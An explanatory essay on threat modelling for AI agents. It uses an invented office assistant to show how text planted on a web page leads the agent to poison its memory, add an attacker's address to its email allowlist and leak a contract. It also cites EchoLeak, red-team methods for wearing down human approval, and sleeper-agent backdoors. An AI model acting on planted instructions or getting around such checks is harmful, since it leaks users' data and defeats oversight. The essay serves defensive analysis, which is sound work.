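# Why threat taxonomies undercount risk in AI agents built from many parts

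## Agents, threat matrices, kill chains and attack graphs: the basic terms

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, often with a memory that lasts between sessions. Before a company gives an agent access to its files, a security team usually tries to work out what an attacker could do with it. The team commonly uses a threat taxonomy, a fixed list of named threat types that it considers one at a time. A threat matrix arranges this list as a grid, for example with the parts of the system down the side and time scales along the top.

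Such lists can understate the risk because an agent joins many parts, and an attacker can use several of them in a row. Security people call this sequence an attack chain, in which each step makes the next one possible and the last does the harm. Any one step may look like ordinary office work. An agent's combinatorial exposure is the risk that comes from combinations and sequences of its parts, beyond the risk of each part alone.

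### The parts of an agent, and the loop that joins them

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a security non-profit, describes an agent by its planning, memory and use of tools. The central part is the model, a program that continues text. The planner is usually the same model, instructed to break a goal into steps and revise them as results come in. Short-term memory holds the record of the current session, and long-term memory keeps information after the session ends. A tool is a function that the agent's software runs at the model's request, such as a web search or a database query. Granados (2026) points out in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that, without tools, a model can only suggest steps for the user to carry out by hand.

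An agent can also gain new abilities from skills, which are installable packages of instructions, sometimes with code. In the Agent Skills format, an open standard that Anthropic originally developed, a skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions. At startup the agent loads only the skill's name and description. When a task matches the description, it loads the full instructions, follows them and may run the bundled code. The skill's author therefore writes text that the model will later treat as guidance.

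The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard way of connecting tools to an agent. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and its main software kits have close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the July 2026 release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026). A separate standard, Agent2Agent, covers messages between agents, for example when a coordinating agent gives subtasks to specialists.

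These parts work together in a loop. The agent's software assembles one long text from the agent's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and anything retrieved from memory. The model continues that text with either an answer or a request to run a tool on some input. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the text and gives the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The software may also save information to long-term memory during the loop and retrieve it in a later session.

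A handoff is the point where one part's output becomes another part's input, and the loop contains many of them. Often the model itself passes the data between parts. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dropped built-in sessions, so a tool that has to keep track of something across calls now issues a visible label, which the model later passes back as an input. MCP's developers recommend this partly because the model can see the label and move it between tools. For handoffs between agents, *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three direct channels: short-term memory, long-term memory that persists across runs, and output fed directly to another agent as input.

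### The office assistant, and prompt injection

Consider a small invented agent, the office assistant. It has five abilities:

- it fetches web pages;
- it reads local files;
- it keeps a long-term memory;
- it sends email, but only to addresses in its settings file;
- it can edit that settings file.

Each of these abilities is easy to defend on its own. The restriction on email is a sensible control, and editing the settings is convenient when the user takes on a new accountant. But the agent can use the fifth ability to undo the restriction in the fourth.

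Now suppose the user asks for a summary of a supplier's price page, and somebody has planted a sentence there telling AI assistants to note a new email address for the supplier's accounts office. When the assistant fetches the page, its words enter the same long text as the user's request, and the model may act on the planted sentence as if the user had written it. Planting text that an agent reads and then follows as an instruction is called prompt injection. It has happened to real products. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes EchoLeak, an exploit in which Microsoft's Copilot leaked data through email, using the victim's permissions and without the victim clicking anything.

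Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, groups prompt injection with older security failures in which a computer treats data as commands. In a buffer overflow, an overlong piece of data ends up running as code. In SQL injection, an attacker puts commands into a database entry. Databases let a programmer send commands and data separately, which largely prevents SQL injection, but language models have no such separation. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, focuses on this difference and recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can trick into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. The agency doubts that anyone will ever fully stop these attacks, because for the model "there is only ever 'next token'" (quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI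 prompt injection risks*).

Filtering for suspicious phrases offers limited protection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means deceiving people with a plausible story. A note about a supplier's new address, for example, is highly plausible and might contain no suspicious phrases.

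### The habit of listing

Security teams were listing threats long before they had agents to worry about. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, gave Microsoft's product teams six categories to check a design against. Their initials spell STRIDE:

- spoofing, or passing as someone else;
- tampering with data;
- repudiation, meaning that a person can do something and later deny it, because nobody can trace it;
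- information disclosure;
- denial of service, which makes a system unusable;
- elevation of privilege, which gives an attacker more rights than they should have.

The paper appeared in an internal journal and, according to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*, stayed out of public view for over a decade. Meanwhile the list grew into something like a grid. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack (2008) describes "STRIDE per element", in which a team diagrams how data flows through a product and looks for STRIDE threats at each element. He presents the method as usable by non-experts, which is a large part of its appeal.

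Kohnfelder and Garg wrote that in sophisticated attacks "one minor break-in leads to another", and they advised teams to find the weakest link and strengthen it. But STRIDE's six categories give a team no place to record which break-in leads to which. The categories also overlap. A Microsoft engineer conceded in *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* that a successful elevation of privilege could result in tampering, so one attack may appear in two categories, and a list can overcount threats as well as undercount them.

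The largest list in common use is ATT&CK, which the American research organisation MITRE began in 2013 as a record of how intruders behave inside corporate networks. In MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* a tactic is the "why" of an action, such as getting hold of passwords, and a technique is the "how". Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, date the first public release to May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the October 2026 version for business networks. (OWASP now keeps a top ten for agents, in the same spirit.)

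Strom and colleagues warn against using ATT&CK as a checklist. They give the example of a command that displays a computer's network settings, which ATT&CK includes because intruders run it to find out where they are. People also run it to fix a bad connection, so an alarm at every use would be excessive. Defenders can't judge a use of the command from its ATT&CK entry alone, because its significance depends on what happened before and after it.

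### The habit of tracing paths

The other habit is to start from what the attacker wants and work out how they could get it. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, made one version popular, having filed for a patent on the idea in December 1996. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at its root and the ways of reaching it as branches. In his example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or arranging for someone to install it badly. These are alternatives, so Schneier joins them with an OR. He uses an AND for steps that are all required. To overhear the combination, for instance, the thief has to be listening and also has to get the owner to say it aloud. An analyst can put a cost on each of the lowest branches and work upwards. An OR takes the cost of its cheapest branch and an AND takes the sum of its branches, so the figure at the root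 is the cost of the cheapest attack. Schneier admits that an analyst may always forget an attack, which the calculation then leaves out.

A year before that article, Phillips and Swiler described the attack graph in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*. Each node is a state an attack can reach, such as control of a certain machine with a certain level of access. Each edge is an action that leads from one state to another, weighted by its probability of success, time or cost. Standard shortest-path algorithms find the easiest routes to whatever the owner wants to protect. Phillips and Swiler were reacting against the scanning tools of their day, which checked each machine against a "laundry list" of weak settings and did not identify "linked attacks potentially more harmful than individual attacks". Because a path can join pieces of several known attacks, a graph can contain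 an attack that nobody has written down before. It can also contain loops, as when an intruder returns to the first machine with higher privileges.

Many later graphs use nodes that each represent less information. Gandhi and colleagues distinguish the state graph, in which each node represents the condition of the whole network, from the attribute graph, in which each node represents a single fact, such as a vulnerability or precondition. Attribute graphs stay manageable on large systems, where the number of whole-network states becomes enormous.

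The kill chain came from the military. American targeting doctrine used the term for the steps of finding a target, engaging it and assessing the result. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, working at the defence company Lockheed Martin, turned it round to describe an intruder's progress in seven stages:

1. reconnaissance, or choosing and studying a target;
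2. weaponization, or preparing the malicious file;
3. delivery;
4. exploitation, when the intruder's code runs;
5. installation of something that lasts;
6. command and control, a channel back to the intruder;
7. actions on objectives, most often the theft of data.

An intruder has to get through every stage of a kill chain, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary", and defenders have several chances to stop the same intrusion. The stages follow a set order, unlike the tactics in ATT&CK, which have no fixed sequence and need not all occur in a single intrusion.

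### One attack, described three ways

When the office assistant summarises the supplier's page from the earlier example, it follows the planted sentence and saves a note that the supplier's accounts office has a new address, which belongs to the attacker. A week later, the user asks the assistant to send the signed contract to the supplier's accounts office. The assistant retrieves the note, finds that the address is missing from its settings file, adds it, opens the contract and sends it. Someone watching one step at a time would have seen nothing odd.

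A list might record this attack in a row for false information in long-term memory, with memory as the affected part, medium severity, and the user's ability to review saved notes as the control. This row is useful because it identifies a real weakness and a remedy. However, the stolen contract belongs in a different row, under information disclosure, and nothing in the list connects the two.

The table sets out the same events as stages and as a path.

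| Step | Kill chain stage | What the attacker has gained |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant fetches the page | Delivery | Planted text in the model's input |
| It saves the false note | Exploitation and installation | A false note in long-term memory |
| It adds the address to its settings | Actions on objectives | An address that the assistant may write to |
| It opens the contract | Actions on objectives | The contract in the model's input |
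| It sends the email | Actions on objectives | The contract |

The stages record the order of the steps and show that the defender had an early chance to stop the attack, before the note was in memory. They fit the later steps less well. Three of the five steps fall into the last stage, including the change of settings that removes the one real restriction on email. No step corresponds to command and control, because the note works without further contact with the attacker.

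The last column, read downwards, is a path through an attack graph, except that the final step needs both the permitted address and the contract, an AND in Schneier's terms. A fuller graph would also show a second route, in which the planted text instructs the assistant to change its settings, get the contract and send the email in one session, without using long-term memory. This route is cruder and perhaps easier to notice, but it changes the advice, because blocking writes to memory would cut only the first route, while removing the assistant's ability to edit its settings would cut both. The team could not have learned this from the row or the single line of stages, and could learn it from the graph only if somebody had thought to include the second route.

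### Four meanings of "undercount"

When people say a taxonomy undercounts risk, they may mean any of four failings, and fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the others.

In the simplest sense, a threat taxonomy undercounts risk when it lists too few attacks. The office assistant's list has a row for false notes and a row for leaked files, but none for the chain of steps that leads from a false note to a leaked file. A team could add that row, but it would then have to ask whether other chains are missing too.

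A list can also include the right threat but rate its severity too low. On its own, a false note in memory only briefly annoys the user, so a reasonable person might rate it as minor. The serious consequence comes three steps later and is listed in another row, which someone else may have filled in.

A threat list can also hide gaps in coverage. Every row of the assistant's list can have a control beside it, such as letting the user review saved notes or sending email only to approved addresses, and the grid will look complete. Yet no control checks whether an address from a web page is about to be written to the settings file. Strom and colleagues describe a related problem within a single row. A team that watches for one command may believe it has covered a technique, when an intruder can get the same information with a different command.

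The last failing concerns likelihood. Suppose each of the five steps succeeds half the time in tests. Multiplying the five rates gives the whole chain about a 3% chance of success, but this calculation is valid only if the steps succeed or fail independently. Phillips and Swiler state this assumption when they use their algorithms to look for the most likely paths. In an agent, one piece of planted text may drive several steps, and wording that gets past the first may well get past the rest. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, the chain's chance of success would be 50%.

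## Filling in a threat matrix and what it can tell you

An assessor fills in a threat matrix by taking the system one part at a time and asking what an attacker could do to that part and how soon the harm would follow. Published methods supply a starting list of threats, so the result depends less on what one person remembers.

MAESTRO, a method designed for AI agents, is typical. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) divides the work into six steps. The team breaks the system into parts, lists the threats to each part, looks for threats that cross from one part to another, rates every threat by likelihood and impact, plans controls for the serious ones, and installs the controls and keeps monitoring.

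### A small grid for the office assistant

A small grid is enough for the office assistant. It has a row for each of the assistant's five abilities and two columns, one for harm in the same session and one for harm in a later session. The names in brackets come from OWASP.

| Ability | Harm in the same session | Harm in a later session |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching web pages | Planted text changes what the assistant is trying to do (goal manipulation) | |
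| Reading local files | The assistant opens files that the task doesn't need (tool misuse) | |
| Long-term memory | | A false note misleads the assistant (memory poisoning) |
| Sending email | A private file goes to the wrong approved address (tool misuse) | |
| Editing the settings file | An attacker's address joins the approved list (privilege compromise) | The address is still on the list next month (privilege compromise) |

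Even a grid this small is useful. The settings file has an entry in both columns, which might prompt someone to ask why the assistant can edit it at all. An empty cell beside "reading local files" could mean that nothing can go wrong there, or that nobody has thought about it. Here something can go wrong, because a document that an outsider shares with the user today may contain planted text that the assistant reads next month.

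Deciding where a threat belongs in the matrix takes judgement, though. The planted sentence on the supplier's page could go under web pages, where it comes in, under memory, where it stays, or under email, where the harm happens. If the assessor enters it in all three cells, one attack is counted as three threats. If the assessor picks one cell, the other two look safer than they are.

### What the published lists contain

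OWASP's main list has 15 agentic threats. They include memory poisoning, tool misuse, and overwhelming human reviewers with so many requests that they approve them without reading. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the same list to systems in which several agents work together.

OWASP's Top 10 for agents is shorter and leans on real incidents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, give these entries:

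1. agent goal hijack, in which hidden instructions redirect the agent, as in EchoLeak;
2. tool misuse, in which the agent does damage with a legitimate tool;
3. identity and privilege abuse, for example through leaked credentials;
4. supply chain vulnerabilities, such as a poisoned tool that the agent loads while running;
5. unexpected code execution;
6. memory and context poisoning;
7. insecure communication between agents;
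8. cascading failures, in which a false signal spreads through automated steps;
9. exploitation of human trust, in which a confident explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action;
10. rogue agents, whose behaviour departs from what their owners intended.

These entries are different kinds of things. Goal hijack is a way into the system, privilege abuse is more like a middle stage of an attack, and a cascading failure is an outcome. The theft of the office assistant's contract could reasonably go under the first, second, third and sixth entries.

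Still, common names for threats are useful. Sotiropoulos and colleagues wanted a "shared language", and they report that Microsoft and NVIDIA now refer to OWASP's agentic guides in their own guides. If a supplier and a customer mean the same thing by "memory poisoning", they can at least discuss which of them is dealing with it.

MAESTRO adds an architecture to the list. Huang's seven layers are the foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the ecosystem in which agents meet users and other applications. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, part of a playbook for applying the method, starts from OWASP's 15 threats and continues the numbering to 47, with two numbers reserved. It then adds 12 "blindspot vectors", such as a tool whose provider changes its description after the user has approved it. Only the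 first 15 of the resulting 57 entries are official OWASP threats. The list has nearly quadrupled, so it probably isn't finished, and teams using the playbook are also meant to invent local names for any threat that fits none of the existing ones.

Huang does include a separate step for threats that cross layers. In one example, an attacker breaks into the servers that run an agent and tampers with its stored data, which corrupts the next update of the model. But the accompanying list includes only five broad kinds of crossing, such as "lateral movement" and "privilege escalation", so the team has to identify the specific crossings in its system unaided.

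### What a year of attacks added to Microsoft's list

Microsoft published its first taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025, working largely from interviews and threat modelling. By the time it revised the list in June 2026, its red team, the staff who attack the company's systems in order to test them, had spent a year on deployed agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes seven additions:

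- compromise of the plugins, prompt templates and tool servers that an agent relies on;
- goal hijacking that looks like part of the legitimate task;
- a compromised agent that claims false permissions when dealing with a coordinating agent;
- images or hidden text that mislead an agent operating a screen;
- information planted early in a session that biases later steps;
- abuse of the Model Context Protocol and of plugins;
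- disclosure of how the agent works inside.

Most of the red team's findings involve combinations of threats. The team most reliably got around human approval, sometimes by wearing the reviewer down and sometimes by building up harm from steps that didn't seem to need individual review. Prompt injection and memory poisoning often went together, since a single successful injection could plant instructions that the agent carried into later sessions. In several tests, an outside input led to a serious result, such as stolen data, without anyone doing anything after starting the agent.

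Disclosure is the most instructive of the additions. Many of the red team's most damaging attack chains depended on first learning how the system was built, often just by asking it. But an assessor who rated disclosure alone might well put it near the bottom, and Microsoft itself describes leaked instructions in a simple chatbot as mostly a matter of reputation. Microsoft responded to the red team's findings by giving disclosure a category, which will help people look for it but doesn't record which attacks a disclosure makes possible.

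Microsoft gives its frequencies in words such as "high" and "very high", without saying how many tests there were. Its findings therefore show that chains work against deployed agents, but not how often. The company recommends using its taxonomy as "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". For each category, a team should ask whether the failure could happen in its own system, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it.

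### Seven layers and four time classes

The fullest grid so far is the Layered Attack Surface Model. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, built it to find out which parts of the problem researchers had studied. Its rows are seven layers:

1. foundation, meaning the model's trained weights;
2. cognitive, meaning its reasoning and plans while it runs;
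3. memory;
4. tool execution;
5. coordination between agents;
6. ecosystem, meaning the models, packages and tool servers that someone installs before the agent starts;
7. governance, meaning the logs and other records by which people hold the system to account.

The columns group threats by the time between planting an attack and the harm it does. The harm may come in the same call to the model, in the same session, or in a later session through memory. The fourth column covers threats that aren't confined to a session. These include material planted in the model's weights or training data that sits there until something triggers it, and drift in the agent's behaviour over time, which nobody plants.

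Chu searched four databases, found 1,634 records, and kept 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026. Every layer except governance has a test question. The memory question is whether something is written that takes effect when the agent reads it later, and the coordination question is whether the attack would make sense with only one agent. A paper may go into several cells. If its placement is unclear, it goes to the lower layer and the faster time class.

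The 116 papers received 144 cell assignments, an average of 1.24 per paper. In the table below, a dagger marks each cell that no published defence in the survey claims to cover.

| Layer | Same model call | Same session | Later session | Dormant or drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 13 | 9 † | 4 † | 6 † |
| Cognitive | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Memory | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Tool execution | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3 † |
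| Coordination | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 † |
| Ecosystem | 8 | 3 | 1 † | 0 † |
| Governance | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The bottom right corner is nearly empty. The six cells for the three highest layers and the two slowest time classes hold 9 of the 144 assignments, or 6.3%, where an even spread would have put about 31. None of the ten security benchmarks in the survey tests for harm in the two slowest classes, so it is hard to test whether a defence works there. A matrix is most useful for deciding what to research next when it reveals gaps like these.

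Chu did all the coding alone, and nobody checked whether a second person would have placed the papers in the same cells. Dropping papers at random or moving them between cells kept the corner's share between about 4.8% and 8.3%, but Chu acknowledges that such tests can't reveal a consistent bias in the coder's judgement. The rules also bias the corner's count in both directions. Sending doubtful papers to lower layers and faster classes reduces it, while including 26 recent papers partly because they dealt with neglected areas increases it. The search left out most security conference talks, company advisories and red-team reports, which may contain some of the missing work. The corner is still probably thin in the academic literature, because no plausible handful of corrections would raise its count from 9 to 31.

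Chu also claims that the neglected corner holds the most severe threats, but this claim has less support. The survey doesn't score severity, and one of its three examples of a severe threat, corrupted long-term memory, falls outside the corner because Chu's own rules assign it to the memory layer.

The figures on defence also need care. Chu counts 7 of the 28 cells as having no published defence and says that three of the seven contain documented attacks. But Chu also places an experiment on "sleeper agents", which showed that a model can keep a hidden trigger through safety training, in two other undefended cells, both in the foundation row. The number with documented attacks should therefore be at least five. One of those two placements also breaks the survey's rules, because it is in the later-session column, which is reserved for attacks that write to memory, and the sleeper agents didn't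 do that. Since Chu didn't always follow the survey's own rules, two members of a company's security team will surely sometimes place the same attack in different cells.

A grid can also help readers spot a cause that many entries share. Many prompt injections, for example, have the same root cause, which is that a tool's results enter the model's text with no mark of how far to trust them. Chu reports that this is the root cause of every attack in the tool layer, but that is too strong, since the same row includes research on agents that break into other people's software, where nobody has tricked the agent.

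A threat's location can also be more useful than its label. Chu compares two incidents that would both fall under an older OWASP heading for insecure plugins. In one, a malicious email tool secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker. In the other, text in a project's files led a coding assistant to run an attacker's commands. The first calls for verifying a tool before loading it, and the second for limiting what the agent may do after reading a file. Chu chose the OWASP heading and others might choose a different one, but a team that had only the heading could easily choose the wrong control.

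### How the grid records a chain

Chu is aware of chains. One running example in the survey is an invented customer service agent that receives a PDF with a hidden instruction to approve a certain customer's large refunds without checking. The agent saves the instruction to memory. Six weeks later, in another session, it approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000, though the log of each session looks routine.

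A paper that demonstrated this attack would get one mark under tool execution and another under memory. A paper that described two unrelated attacks, one on tools and one on memory, would get the same two marks, so readers can't tell from the marks that the first step of this attack made the second possible. Chu draws several chains in a separate diagram but doesn't use it in the counts.

The problem doesn't arise for most of the papers, because they occupy a single cell. There are 144 assignments for 116 papers, so at most 28 papers have more than one. Most papers may have only one cell because researchers mostly study one kind of attack at a time, or because Chu coded each paper by its main contribution. Either way, the table covers research on individual steps much better than research on sequences.

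### When a control at one layer can't detect an attack at another

Chu gives a mathematical reason for having controls at every layer, called defence non-transferability. Take a detector *d* whose alerts depend only on data from one layer. Take an attack whose payload, meaning the harmful material that the attacker plants, appears only in a different layer and leaves the detector's data statistically unchanged. Then:

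Pr(*d* raises an alert, given the attack) = Pr(*d* raises an alert, given no attack)

If a detector receives the same distribution of data with or without an attack, it raises alerts at the same rate in both cases. For instance, a filter on what the user types can't catch a false note that is already in memory. Counting controls therefore overstates the protection of a team that has five controls on user input and none on memory.

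This argument holds only if the payload stays in one layer. But in the office assistant, the false address arrives in a tool's result, moves into memory, influences a plan, and ends up in the settings file and in an outgoing email. A check on outgoing email might well catch the theft because it reads data that the attack has changed, even though the note that caused the theft was in memory. Any attack that does harm through a tool must leave some trace in the tool layer.

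Chu states that the theorem doesn't cover attacks whose payload spans layers. The theorem is a sound argument against relying on a single control, but it doesn't show that a control at one layer is useless against an attack chain that began at another.

### What a coverage percentage measures

A team choosing between these frameworks can compare scores for 16 of them in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026). OWASP's agentic work scored highest, with 65.3% coverage.

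To get this figure, the team wrote an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems and had a generative AI model propose threats from it, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A certified specialist in agent systems reviewed them, and the team organised the threats into 193 main items in nine categories, such as memory poisoning and data leakage. Each framework was scored from 1 to 3 on each item, and an item counted as covered if the score was at least 2. OWASP covered 126 of the 193 items, or 65.3%, but scored 3 on only 28, or 14.5% of the total.

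The percentage measures how much of one team's list a document covers, and roughly how fully. It doesn't measure the share of attacks a company would stop by following OWASP's advice. Every item counts equally, although the threats range from tricking an agent into running downloaded code to distorting a cloud computing bill. If the team had split data leakage into twice as many items, all 16 percentages would probably have changed. A framework could also score 100% by discussing the 193 threats separately, without explaining how one leads to another.

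According to the abstract, no framework achieves "majority coverage of any single category". That can't be right under the same definition of coverage, because a framework that covers 65% of all the items must cover more than half of the items in at least one category. Perhaps "majority coverage" there means the top score. The comparison is more useful for identifying relative weaknesses. Averaged over all 16 frameworks, data leakage (1.34) and non-determinism (1.23) scored lowest. Non-determinism means that an agent may behave differently when given the same input twice.

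Other ways of comparing frameworks give different results. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) rates them yes, partial or no. For systems with several agents and tools, it rates OWASP "Partial" and Cisco's own framework "Yes". These ratings may be correct, but Cisco chose the criteria used to judge its own framework.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports coverage more carefully. It presents a set of test attacks called ACE and compares it with 25 OWASP categories, ten for language models and 15 for agents. It reports that ACE has at least one attack in 11 categories, partly covers three, and leaves out the other 11. The paper adds that having an attack in a category is a claim about "presence rather than exhaustive coverage". Anyone thinking of using the tests can look up what is missing.

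### Several labels, but no order

If one cell is too narrow for an attack, an obvious remedy is to give it several labels. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, did this in September 2026 after reviewing 66 studies. They describe each threat by four sets of labels:

- the surfaces it affects, such as memory or tools;
- the boundaries it crosses, such as the one between an agent and its environment;
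- the security properties it violates, such as confidentiality;
- the kinds of agent system in which researchers have tried it.

This suits the office assistant better than a single cell does. One of the surfaces, "policy and logic", includes the constraints on what an agent may do, so the settings file fits naturally there. It doesn't fit naturally anywhere in Chu's grid. Changing the file affects which tool calls succeed, which suggests the tool layer, but the change is also in place before the next session starts, which suggests the ecosystem.

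Baek and colleagues also looked at 22 studies that had attacked real agents and published their code, data or prompts. Most dealt with prompts, memory and tools in a single agent. Fewer dealt with persistent attacks, attacks through the human user or attacks on complex groups of agents. This pattern broadly agrees with Chu's map, but the two reviews draw on overlapping literature, and Baek and colleagues say the gaps they found describe only the studies they selected.

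The labels leave out the order of events and what caused what, as Baek and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the supplier's page tells the office assistant to add the attacker's address and send the contract immediately, and only then to save a note that the address is the supplier's, so that later documents go there too. This attack affects the same surfaces as the original, crosses the same boundary and violates the same properties, so it gets the same labels. But a user who reviews the assistant's notes at the end of each day would prevent the original theft, in which the contract is sent a week after the note is saved, and would be too late to prevent the new one.

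## Why the number of cells is not the number of ways to attack

A list has one entry for each part or threat, however many ways there are to arrange them. The office assistant's five abilities have 2⁵ = 32 subsets, and leaving out the empty one and the five single ones gives 26 combinations of two or more. If order matters, an attacker could use two or more different abilities in 320 sequences, of which 5 × 4 = 20 use two abilities, 60 use three, 120 use four and 120 use all five.

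The same arithmetic on Chu's grid of 28 cells gives 28 × 27 × 26 = 19,656 ordered sequences of three different cells. Someone who reviews the grid one cell at a time makes 28 checks and looks at none of these sequences.

Chu's columns stand for delays, and the larger total counts three delays per chain, though a whole chain arguably has only one. With one delay, a chain through three different layers can take only 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 840 forms. Under either count, hardly any of the sequences are attacks.

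### Most sequences lead nowhere

In most sequences, one step does nothing to make the next one possible. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026), a paper on agent skills, gives a test for whether one skill leads to another. The first skill must produce something, such as an output or a side effect, that changes the second skill's input, whether the agent uses the second skill, or how the agent judges it. These links depend on the task and the session, so two skills may be linked in one job but not in another.

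Suppose an attacker wants the office assistant to email a private contract to the attacker's own address, and can reach the assistant only by planting text on a web page. The assistant must then fetch the page first, which rules out 256 of the 320 sequences, and send the email last. In between, it must read the contract and add the attacker's address to its settings file, in either order, which gives two sequences without memory. If the assistant also uses its memory between the first and last steps, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 more.

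So 8 of the 320 sequences, or 2.5%, end in this theft. Two others complete the theft at the fourth step and then save a note, which might help with a later theft. Other harms, such as sending a file to the wrong approved address, each result from only a few sequences. Even the count of eight overstates the security team's work, because all eight sequences depend on the assistant's ability to edit its settings.

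The total of 320 also omits attacks that use the same ability more than once. In the theft that relies on a false note, the assistant uses its memory twice, to save the note and to retrieve it a week later. If the attacker plants text in a shared document instead of a web page, the assistant has to read two files, the document and then the contract. Allowing repeats raises the number of sequences of two to five steps from 320 to 3,900, and an attack can have more than five steps.

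### A harm that belongs to neither part

Some harms occur only when several conditions hold at once. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who installs a research assistant skill that only reads files and a helper skill that only contacts outside services. Neither skill can leak a file alone, but an agent with both can read a private file and send it to a stranger.

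Wang and colleagues built a checker that sorts what skills can do into eight capabilities and looks for ten forbidden patterns. One pattern is file reading together with an outgoing connection. Using the same rule, the checker passes a skill that reads files and a skill that opens outgoing connections when it checks each alone, but flags them as a pair. Reviewing each skill more carefully would not reveal the leak, because neither skill contains it. But a flagged pair isn't necessarily dangerous, and only about one in five of the checker's flags on real skills held up when people audited them.

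### Spera's theorem

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) states as a theorem that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden outcome together even when neither can reach any alone.

The proof uses a directed hypergraph. An arrow in an ordinary directed graph runs from one point to another, but an arrow in a directed hypergraph can start from several points and applies only when all of them are present. A capability hypergraph consists of a finite set *V* of capabilities and a set of rules of the form *S* → *T*, where *S* and *T* are sets of capabilities with no members in common. An agent that has everything in *S* also gets everything in *T*. Spera counts outcomes as capabilities too, so "a stranger has the file" can be a member of *V*.

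The closure of a starting set *A*, written cl(*A*), is the smallest set that contains *A* and obeys every rule. It is everything that an agent starting with *A* can eventually reach. An analyst can compute it in rounds:

- *C*₀ = *A*
- *C*ᵢ₊₁ = *C*ᵢ plus every *T* that has a rule *S* → *T* with all of *S* already in *C*ᵢ

The analyst stops when a round adds nothing new, which takes at most as many rounds as there are capabilities. A set of capabilities *A* is safe if its closure, cl(*A*), contains no forbidden capability. According to the theorem, two sets can each be safe while their union is unsafe.

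Three capabilities are enough to prove it. Let *r* be reading private files, *s* sending data to strangers, and *f* the forbidden outcome that a stranger has a private file. The only rule is {*r*, *s*} → {*f*}. There are two agents, one with *r* and the other with *s*.

- cl({*r*}) = {*r*}, because the rule also needs *s*. The first agent is safe.
- cl({*s*}) = {*s*}, because the rule also needs *r*. The second agent is safe.
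- cl({*r*, *s*}) = {*r*, *s*, *f*}, which contains *f*. The two agents together are unsafe.

This can't happen if every arrow starts from a single capability. Anything the pair could reach would then be at the end of a chain that starts from one capability, and an agent with that capability could follow the chain alone. An analyst who uses only such arrows must either leave out the arrows to *f*, which misses the leak, or draw one from *r* and another from *s*, which marks both agents as dangerous on their own. Schneier's attack trees avoid this problem by allowing an AND, and Spera acknowledges that an ordinary graph can do the same with extra nodes for conjunctions.

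Spera doesn't claim that the mathematics is new, and notes that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. In *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera rewrites the rules in Datalog, a simple logical language for databases, where the example becomes "if has(*r*) and has(*s*), then has(*f*)". The theorem then restates the familiar fact that two databases together can support a conclusion that neither supports alone. The translation also has practical benefits, including faster ways to recompute a closure after a change.

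### Two unsafe combinations out of 26

Closure gives the office assistant's team a more useful count than the raw totals. Suppose again that the attacker has planted text on a page that the assistant will fetch. Four rules describe the theft:

1. Fetching pages puts the planted text in the model's input.
2. The planted text and the ability to edit settings put the attacker's address on the approved list.
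3. The planted text and the ability to read files put the contract in the model's input.
4. The approved address, the contract and the ability to send email put the contract in the attacker's hands.

When the closure starts from all five abilities, the first round adds the planted text, the second adds the address and the contract, and the third adds the theft. Removing any one of fetching, reading, emailing or editing keeps the theft out of the closure, but removing memory does not. So only two of the 26 combinations are unsafe, the one with all five abilities and the one with all but memory.

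Spera calls a set minimal unsafe if it is unsafe but removing any one member would make it safe. Here the only such set of abilities is fetching, reading, emailing and editing, and all eight sequences from the earlier count contain it. The team can therefore block all eight by restricting any one of the four abilities.

Computing a closure is fast even for large systems. An analyst can therefore quickly check whether a given set is minimal unsafe by computing the closure of the whole set, then of the set with each member left out in turn. Spera classes this check as coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody knows a fast general method, but that claim appears to be mistaken because this method is fast. Finding every minimal unsafe set can be slow, however, because the number of such sets can grow exponentially with the size of the system.

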